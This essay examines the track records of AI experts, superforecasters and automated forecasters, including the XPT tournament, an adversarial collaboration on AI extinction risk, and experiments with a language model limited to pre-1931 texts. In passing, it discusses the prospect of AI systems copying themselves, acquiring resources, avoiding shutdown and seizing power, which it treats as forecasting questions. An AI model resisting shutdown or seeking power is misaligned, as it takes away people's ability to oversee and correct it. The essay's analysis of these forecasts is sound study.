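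Alexander suspects that the researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless says "about six years" whenever anyone asks. If AI does the task in 2022, that answer turns out to be right for people who gave it in 2016 but six years too late for people who gave it in 2022. The data partly support this, since the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between staying the same and remaining the same number of years away.

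This should make us cautious about any single success by AI experts, including their better forecasts in XPT. Similar groups of experts answered the same questions twice, and their forecasts looked excellent the first time and terrible the second. Some of the forecasts behind the first result also look worse now. The 2016 group expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025.

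The researchers' longer forecasts were inconsistent. When Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138. Consistency doesn't depend on knowing the subject, so superforecasters might be expected to do better, and they did, though not perfectly. In the survey after XPT, their median chance of a year of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The AI experts' figures dropped further, from 15% to 5%.

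### The same questions for both groups in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT surprised nearly everyone who answered these surveys. Forecasters since then have known how fast AI can improve. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public.

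The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the survey of late 2025. In one question, respondents predicted the best score an AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

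The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but the test is small. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no leading model had solved. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time by luck. Several companies are testing several models on changing sets of problems, so the chance that at least one of them gets a lucky result is higher than 5%. I would still bet against the median expert, but because of the general trend in programming rather than this one score.

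A later survey covered a measure that is easier to interpret. METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, times human experts on a large set of software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer. A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 both expected the best model's 80% horizon to be about 3.5 hours at the end of the year.

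METR's 80% horizon had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so the forecasts allowed for an increase of only about 13% in seven months. The 50% horizon had been doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would double twice by the end of December and reach about 12 hours. METR's later measurements haven't settled whether the forecasts were too low, partly because the best models are now close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. But unless progress nearly stopped in May, both groups' forecasts were too low again.

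They were also too low by about the same amount. In these surveys, experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers, and when they disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress. In XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but the two groups now give similar dates for AGI. The median panellist in each group gave an 80% chance that AGI, which was defined as having to outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work, would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

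Superforecasters may have underestimated AI in 2022 simply because they knew less about it than they do now. If the cause were that their skill consists of expecting little change, it is hard to see why their forecasts would now match the experts'. Claim (c) may therefore describe a temporary handicap that a good forecaster overcomes by reading about the subject. This is uncertain because the two surveys used different definitions and the panel's experts include many economists, who may expect AGI later than AI researchers do.

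### Forecasters who expected too much too soon

So far nearly all the errors have been underestimates. The records of people who expect very fast progress are more mixed, so these errors alone don't show that the best forecaster of AI is whoever gives the earliest date.

The best known of their forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, who had written about the Good Judgment Project for AI Impacts, and several colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been very roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, while most of their less precise predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025,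 but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

A larger group of enthusiasts made the same kind of mistake on that test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better than humans by 2030. Here are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
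|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

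Overall this is a good record, and much better than that of XPT's participants on AI. Some of the forecasts were easier than they look, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so many respondents had seen part of the increase before they answered. The overestimate on SWE-bench may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the problems that models most often failed and found that those with faulty tests made up about 16% of the whole set, so a score of 88% may have been nearly impossible.

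The enthusiasts expected far too little revenue, which counts against the idea that they succeed by always guessing high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In XPT too, beliefs about the distant future had no clear connection with accuracy about the near future.

Epoch AI mentions that Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th out of 421, and that Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. Wildeford's rank would put him in the top 4% on a novel subject, as we would expect if r were well above zero. But one person's result is very little evidence about r. We would need to know how everyone else with a strong record did.

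Individual specialists have revised their forecasts toward both slower and faster progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a safety researcher lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. After several stronger models appeared, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that they had exceeded his expectations twice in a row. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reports that the software predictions already seemed much too conservative about a month later.

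AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved the dates in *AI 2027* earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than do without it, went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's dates slightly closer still. People who follow AI full-time therefore expected somewhat too much progress in 2025 and too little in early 2026. Errors that change direction are less worrying than errors that always go the same way, though nobody can correct them by simply adding or subtracting a few years. These errors also suggest that q, the correlation between knowing a subject and forecasting novel questions about it, is above zero, but that even the best-informed people can be wrong by a year or two when forecasting the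 next year or two.

### From test scores to an industrial revolution

Almost all the AI forecasts that researchers have been able to score are about test results. The forecaster of 1400 faced a question about society, and a forecaster in 1780 who correctly predicted how powerful steam engines would be in 1790 could still have been wrong about wages, cities and empires. XPT's nearest equivalent to the Industrial Revolution is its question about a year of 15% economic growth, which will stay open until 2100 unless such a year comes sooner. A forecaster could badly underestimate MATH scores and still be right about growth if businesses are slow to use what AI can do.

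Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast several test scores more accurately than revenue or public opinion, and their errors on those two were in opposite directions. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Revenue is only an early sign of economic change, since a company can earn $30 billion without changing the growth rate of the world economy.

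METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast the effects on society if AI systems reached various hypothetical levels on tests of AI research ability. This separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what would follow. With only 18 participants, the study was a trial run, but a larger version would help show whether superforecasters have an advantage in forecasting the social effects, where their record is more relevant.

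Forecasters of social change also have trouble agreeing on what counts as an answer. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the expert panel, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and reported how likely the panel thought each was. A reader objected that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Being 51% sure that most panellists will pick the slow scenario is different from expecting 51% of them to pick it. The objection seems right, and if so, these answers will be hard to score as probabilities even once 2030 arrives.

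The AGI question in XPT depends on whether one man, Bostrom, affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. If he does, that result will have been nine times as likely on the experts' forecast. If he doesn't, it will have been only about 1.09 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast (0.99 divided by 0.91), so it would be little evidence that their forecast was better, even if they were right to doubt it.

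## What happened when forecasters and domain experts argued

If superforecasters gave AI low probabilities in 2022 only because they knew little about it, studying and arguing about it should have raised those probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this twice, first in the XPT and then in a smaller experiment in 2023.

### Persuasion in XPT

The XPT rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy and gave them four months to argue, but hardly anyone changed their forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

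Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This is evidence of bias only among the worried, though the unworried could have had the same bias.

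McCluskey, the superforecaster who noticed how few machine-learning experts were in the tournament, had a simpler explanation, that nobody made a good case for worrying about AI. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI progress hype, and he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. Another participant, Damien Laird, noticed that comments became rarer as the tournament went on. So the superforecasters may never have heard the best arguments for worrying.

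The organisers answered by running a second experiment, with fewer people, more time and only one subject.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this experiment, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the XPT, and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records, so the experiment did not cleanly separate forecasting skill from expertise.

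The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

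| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics didn't move in any clear direction. Their median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, and five of them raised their forecasts while four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The experiment had no comparison group of equally worried people who skipped the debate,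 so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed to the changes.

Rivals who work together rarely convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with opponents to test their competing theories. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had new data, but nobody in the AI experiment could observe anything about 2100.

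### Whether they understood each other

The institute considered four possible reasons for the disagreement. The two groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things in the years before 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how the world works in general.

To check for misunderstanding, the organisers asked everyone to list the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed nearly the same arguments for the sceptics' side. The sceptics also summarised most of the concerned group's case well, including the arguments that progress was very fast, that base rates are little help with something unprecedented, and that incentives could make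 developers careless. They left out the group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, but acknowledge that real understanding may take longer than learning to summarise an argument. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, goes further in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying he thinks we can reject that explanation. Critics can always say that participants should have engaged more, but he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

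There is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have failed, either. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, which is too little to become an expert on AI. The experiment shows that forecasters can know the experts' arguments and still reject them, but not what they would think if they had the experts' knowledge.

### The search for a question that would settle it

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things before 2030, some event in those years should narrow their disagreement. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 such events. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

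The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were the median pair on this question:

| Chance of existential catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
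|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%.) This small reduction comes entirely from the case in which METR does not find these abilities and Yael worries less, since the gap widens if METR does find them.

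A result this small doesn't mean the sceptics were stubborn. A person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also expect a better than 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate above 1%, because her current estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave it only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 25%. A positive finding would therefore count strongly against the sceptics' short-term forecasts, while a negative one would favour them only slightly, because the concerned group also thought a negative finding more likely than not.

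The two groups often gave similar forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 70% chance to the coding milestone the organisers had chosen for 2030, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and a 20% chance to the mathematics milestone, compared with 10%. These sceptics therefore didn't doubt everything new. The two groups differed far more about signs of danger.

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know what superforecasters would think in 2030. The concerned group wanted to know whether leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their forecast at all. They treated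 these experts' opinions as if q, the correlation between knowing a subject and forecasting novel questions about it, were zero.

### Agreement about the destination

The groups agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. "Powerful AI" was defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work.

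They also gave similar chances to something very bad happening because of AI within 1,000 years. This included extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. But they expected it at different times:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
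| Any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the periods don't have to add up to the total.)

The organisers then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

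The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay after powerful AI. The last few per cent of tasks might take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run out of useful training data. People might also decide not to use AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance of either happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

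Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, concludes that speed was the biggest difference between the groups. This surprised him, because his own main reason for hope is that AI may start to seek power only gradually, giving people time to learn to control it. He finds it hard to imagine humans still being more powerful than AI in 2450 unless a war has destroyed civilisation.

Some of the 405-year gap may come from the wording of the question. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. Two people who expected the same future but read the question differently could give dates decades or centuries apart.

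Speed explains only part of the disagreement. The institute also lists disagreements about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them, and how well society would respond. Suppose a catastrophe requires powerful AI by 2100 and four more things: AI that soon far surpasses people, dangerous goals, the ability to kill everyone, and a poor response. If powerful AI has about a 90% chance, someone who gives each of the other four a 19% chance ends up at 0.12%, the sceptics' median, and someone who gives each of them 69% ends up at 20%, the concerned group's median. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, although neither person is close to certain about any of the four.

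### The forecaster of 1400 again

These estimates reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Karger thinks the evidence supports explaining the disagreement by differences in long-term expectations and general worldviews, and counts against the other two explanations.

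The sceptics' position looks a lot like that of the forecaster of 1400, who could have accepted that machines would one day do most of the heavy work and still have expected this to take a thousand years, because nothing in her experience had changed quickly. The forecast based on Hanson's growth modes, which put the next revolution around 2780, was wrong in the same way. The two groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median sceptic gave this a 2% chance by 2070, and the median concerned participant 43%. The lowest forecast among the concerned participants, 15%, was above the highest among the sceptics, about 11%.

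The resemblance doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong. We know the forecaster of 1400 should have expected faster change only because we know what happened next. Someone in 1400 who predicted that machines would transform the world by 1445 would have resembled the concerned group and been wrong by centuries. Even the Industrial Revolution started slowly.

On one reading, the sceptics applied a sound default. Dramatic forecasts usually fail, and an argument with many steps can go wrong at any of them. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they worried about it, and said in advance which findings would make them worry more. They still gave very bad outcomes a 30% chance in the long run. If they are right, they learned something from familiar questions that also applies to AI.

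The other interpretation is that the sceptics applied a rule for ordinary times to a case it doesn't fit. They accepted that machines would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work within a lifetime, which has no precedent, but expected the consequences to arrive about as fast as those of earlier technologies. People developed and introduced those technologies. If AI systems do much of that work themselves, the old pace may be a poor guide. This would be a case of claim (c), that a good record on familiar questions is a warning sign, and reading wouldn't be enough to correct it. Superforecasters have since come to agree with experts about when AGI will arrive, but these sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, and their disagreement was about what it would do.

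The second reading seems more plausible to me for the date of 2450 than for the risk of extinction. A delay of more than three centuries after powerful AI requires the obstacles to last that long, while the risk of extinction is low if just one of several steps is unlikely.

Most of the questions about 2030 will have answers by the end of that year, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that does well on them should then be trusted about 2100. Karger warns that XPT's experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong". He adds that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers could be too high or too low. The true probability could therefore lie outside the range between the two groups, where no average of their forecasts can fall. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is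 about 10%, but averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.7%.

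## Automated forecasters and novel questions

The debate between the sceptics and the worried experts took 22 people eight weeks, and most of the questions they argued about are still open. Automated forecasters are much easier to test. These are AI systems that research a question and give a probability, usually within minutes. Their developers can run them on thousands of questions, change the method, and run them again. But they practise mostly on questions about familiar events, so we can ask, as we did about the forecaster of 1400, whether their skill carries over to technological revolutions.

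### How they work

Most automated forecasters use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and add a program called a *scaffold* that takes it through the steps of research. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The system writes search queries, retrieves news articles, ranks them, and reasons from the best ones to a probability. It often does this several times, with different prompts or models, and combines the answers. Combining them cancels some of the errors, as it does with forecasts from a crowd of people.

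For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

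Some developers also train the model on settled questions, rewarding whatever reasoning led to better scores. This works only if the model has no access to the answers. A model trained on news up to 2025 can recall the result of the 2024 election instead of forecasting it, and a careless search may turn up an article published after the event. Lee and colleagues report that such mistakes, along with small samples, undermined several early claims that AI had nearly matched superforecasters.

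A forecaster who works with Preseen, and so has an interest in praising it, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's main advantage is speed. It can use explicit base rates for almost every part of a forecast, where a person short of time would fall back on judgement. AI forecasters may therefore rely even more than people do on base rates, the method that would have helped least in 1400.

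### Results against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases such as economic statistics and share prices. In the summer of 2024, the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for one of the best models (lower is better). In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

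Good Judgment also has money at stake, because it sells human superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters took part only once, in 2024. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the two would compare, and that estimate gets less reliable every month. The objection is a good one despite Good Judgment's financial interest. Superforecasters in 2026 can also use AI for their own research, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends that combination.

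Another objection came from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results, who pointed out that they compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The best AI may therefore have overtaken the typical superforecaster some time before it caught up with the group.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, examined ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, for which each forecaster is given the current market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. (If all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 26 would have seemed to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold, so Dominus used a stricter one.) The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters'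 median. Part of the tie between them may therefore reflect how closely both followed the market, and following the market doesn't help on a question that nobody is betting on.

At Metaculus, humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus reports that the professionals still came out ahead in its spring tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions.

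The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, is open to everyone. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. An AI won for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. During the contest, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

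Luck can make a big difference in a contest of only fifty questions. Preseen's system had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer contest. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. But Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, which suggests that it didn't win by luck alone.

Alexander claims in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that specialised AI systems now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is fairly good evidence that they equal it but little evidence that they beat it.

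A tie on familiar questions may also be weak evidence about novel ones. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because much of what happens is unavoidably uncertain and people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. If they're right, two forecasters of very different ability could score similarly on elections but very differently on questions where people are far from that limit.

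### What short questions teach

Developers need thousands of outcomes to train or choose a system, and only frequent, short-term questions provide that many. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a smaller bot tournament that runs every two weeks. Lee and colleagues list the scarcity of similar past events as a main difficulty in training forecasters, and this scarcity is extreme for industrial revolutions.

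Suppose a developer has 10,000 settled questions, ten of which are about unprecedented changes that happened. She tries making the system slightly more sceptical of dramatic news. This improves the Brier score by 0.001 on each of the 9,990 ordinary questions and worsens it by 0.5 on each of the other ten. The total gain is 9.99 and the total loss is 5, so the average improves and she keeps the adjustment. After many such choices, she could unintentionally end up with a system that is very good at forecasting coups but very bad at forecasting technological revolutions. It would have the skill imagined for the forecaster of 1400, and perhaps also the handicap in claim (c), that a good record on familiar questions is a warning sign.

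But the language model inside the system was trained on far more than forecasting questions, including physics textbooks and histories of the Industrial Revolution. Lee and colleagues cite findings that models' forecasting scores correlate strongly with both the computation used to train them and their ratings as general chatbots. If forecasting accuracy comes mostly from general ability, more of it should carry over to novel questions than if it came from practice at forecasting elections.

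Automated forecasters could eventually help measure r, the correlation between skill on familiar questions and skill on novel ones. Detecting an r of 0.2 takes about 200 forecasters, and ForecastBench already has more than 500. However, many of them are versions of the same few models, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent forecasters. There are also still few novel questions with known outcomes.

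So far there are signs that the skill is narrower than the rankings suggest. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. These questions covered familiar subjects in a different form. To study this further, researchers there are using Freeciv, a computer game about the growth of civilisations. They can replay a game many times and change one decision, which is impossible with the history of Europe after 1400.

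Automated forecasters, like human ones, seem to be weak at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Alexander counts this as another underestimate. He asked the institute's experts whether telling a system to assume rapid AI progress would help. They said the system just raises every AI-related estimate without working out the implications.

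### A forecast that Alexander set aside

In July Alexander also asked the two commercial systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. This was unwelcome news because the movement he belongs to had put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty.

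He decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. Superforecasters, human or automated, have long records on questions such as who will win an election, but there is much less evidence of how well they predict long-term, society-wide and truly strange events. He added that AI experts, including many people in his own movement, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had.

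He also admitted that this was "a bad look", because he predicts in his essay that other people will stubbornly ignore AI forecasters, and he rejected them himself "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

His general point is sound, but it doesn't fit the treaty very well. The AI experts were better at predicting what AI would be able to do, while a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to. The technology for checking compliance is new, but rival powers have negotiated over weapons and inspections many times. His question about colds had a 14-year horizon, far longer than any on which these systems have a record, yet he was pleased that the answers agreed. Any distrust of the 1% because of long horizons should extend to the 7%.

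He could have given the forecast some weight without fully accepting it. For example, someone who thinks the treaty has a 20% chance and gives a third of the weight to the two systems' average of 1.6% would end up at about 14%. The two systems shouldn't count as independent forecasts, since they probably use much the same news and similar language models.

### Schwarz on reasoning beyond the training data

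Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, is more optimistic about novel questions, though his company profits if customers agree with him. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, he says that one of the best human forecasters he has worked with expects FutureSearch's system to beat him on near-term questions that resemble its training data. But the forecaster thinks he would have a huge edge over it in a world transformed by AI, because the system has learned to predict things that have happened, and forecasting in strange times takes imagination.

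Schwarz thinks AI will soon match that kind of imagination too, because it has been improving so fast. He also says that people aren't very good at imagining a world transformed by AI, so the standard is low.

The low standard is the better argument, and it matters for claim (b), which compares the skilled forecaster with other people rather than with the truth. The speed of improvement is less convincing. We know about it mainly from scores on questions like those the systems were built for, so using it to predict performance on very different questions assumes that the skill carries over. Schwarz acknowledges that this is hard to test, but he expects evidence to accumulate as AI does stranger things and people write forecasting questions about them.

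### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers could also run a test much closer to the thought experiment by training many language models only on texts from before a certain date, then asking them for probabilities about later events. Some questions would be about wars and harvests, and others about new technologies, including ones that people hoped for but never got. Researchers could then check whether the models that did best on the wars also did best on the technologies.

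The largest model of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated the surprise of each one from the probability the model assigned to its words. A text with a probability of one in eight, for example, has a surprise of three bits. They then divided each description's surprise by its length. The resulting figure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

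This isn't yet a test of forecasting. The model may assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite because of its vocabulary, and a higher one to a sentence about a coup that nobody could have predicted. The list also contains only events that happened, so it can't show whether the model gives them a higher probability than similar events that didn't happen, as a model with foresight should.

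No one seems to have published scored probability forecasts from a model limited to old texts, so there is no result to compare with the human tournaments. Levine and colleagues plan better tests of how accuracy changes with model size and forecast horizon. Wu reports a related experiment in which six modern models tried to forecast 4,760 scientific breakthroughs made after their knowledge cutoffs, and failed. This failure fits claim (a), that nobody could have foreseen the change, at least as well as claim (b), unless people can do better on the same questions.

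We have some informal answers from talkie. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes 2026 as a world in which steamships link London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in under five. Its answer on war calls a second world war unlikely but raises the possibility of conflict between China and Japan, so it would be hard to mark right or wrong. In allatanys' *「1930年までしか知らないAI」に話を聞いてみた*, a Japanese article, a smaller version predicts that in a century Britain will have the largest economy and the United States the fourth largest, though America's was already the largest in 1930. The steamship and economy answers reflect mistakes about the model's own time, probably because much of its training text was older, so talkie is a poor stand-in for a well-informed person of 1930.

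Later knowledge can also leak into a model. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. The developers used a filter, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used a modern AI model to judge its answers while training it to follow instructions, which could pass on modern ideas. Even a little leakage could make a model seem much better at forecasting than it is.

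An earlier cutoff date leaves less text to train on. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from poor scans. In the developers' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human ones. *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, in Popular Science, describes a student's model that was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 and doesn't always write coherently. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project with a cutoff of 1900 and mentions another model with a cutoff of 1913.

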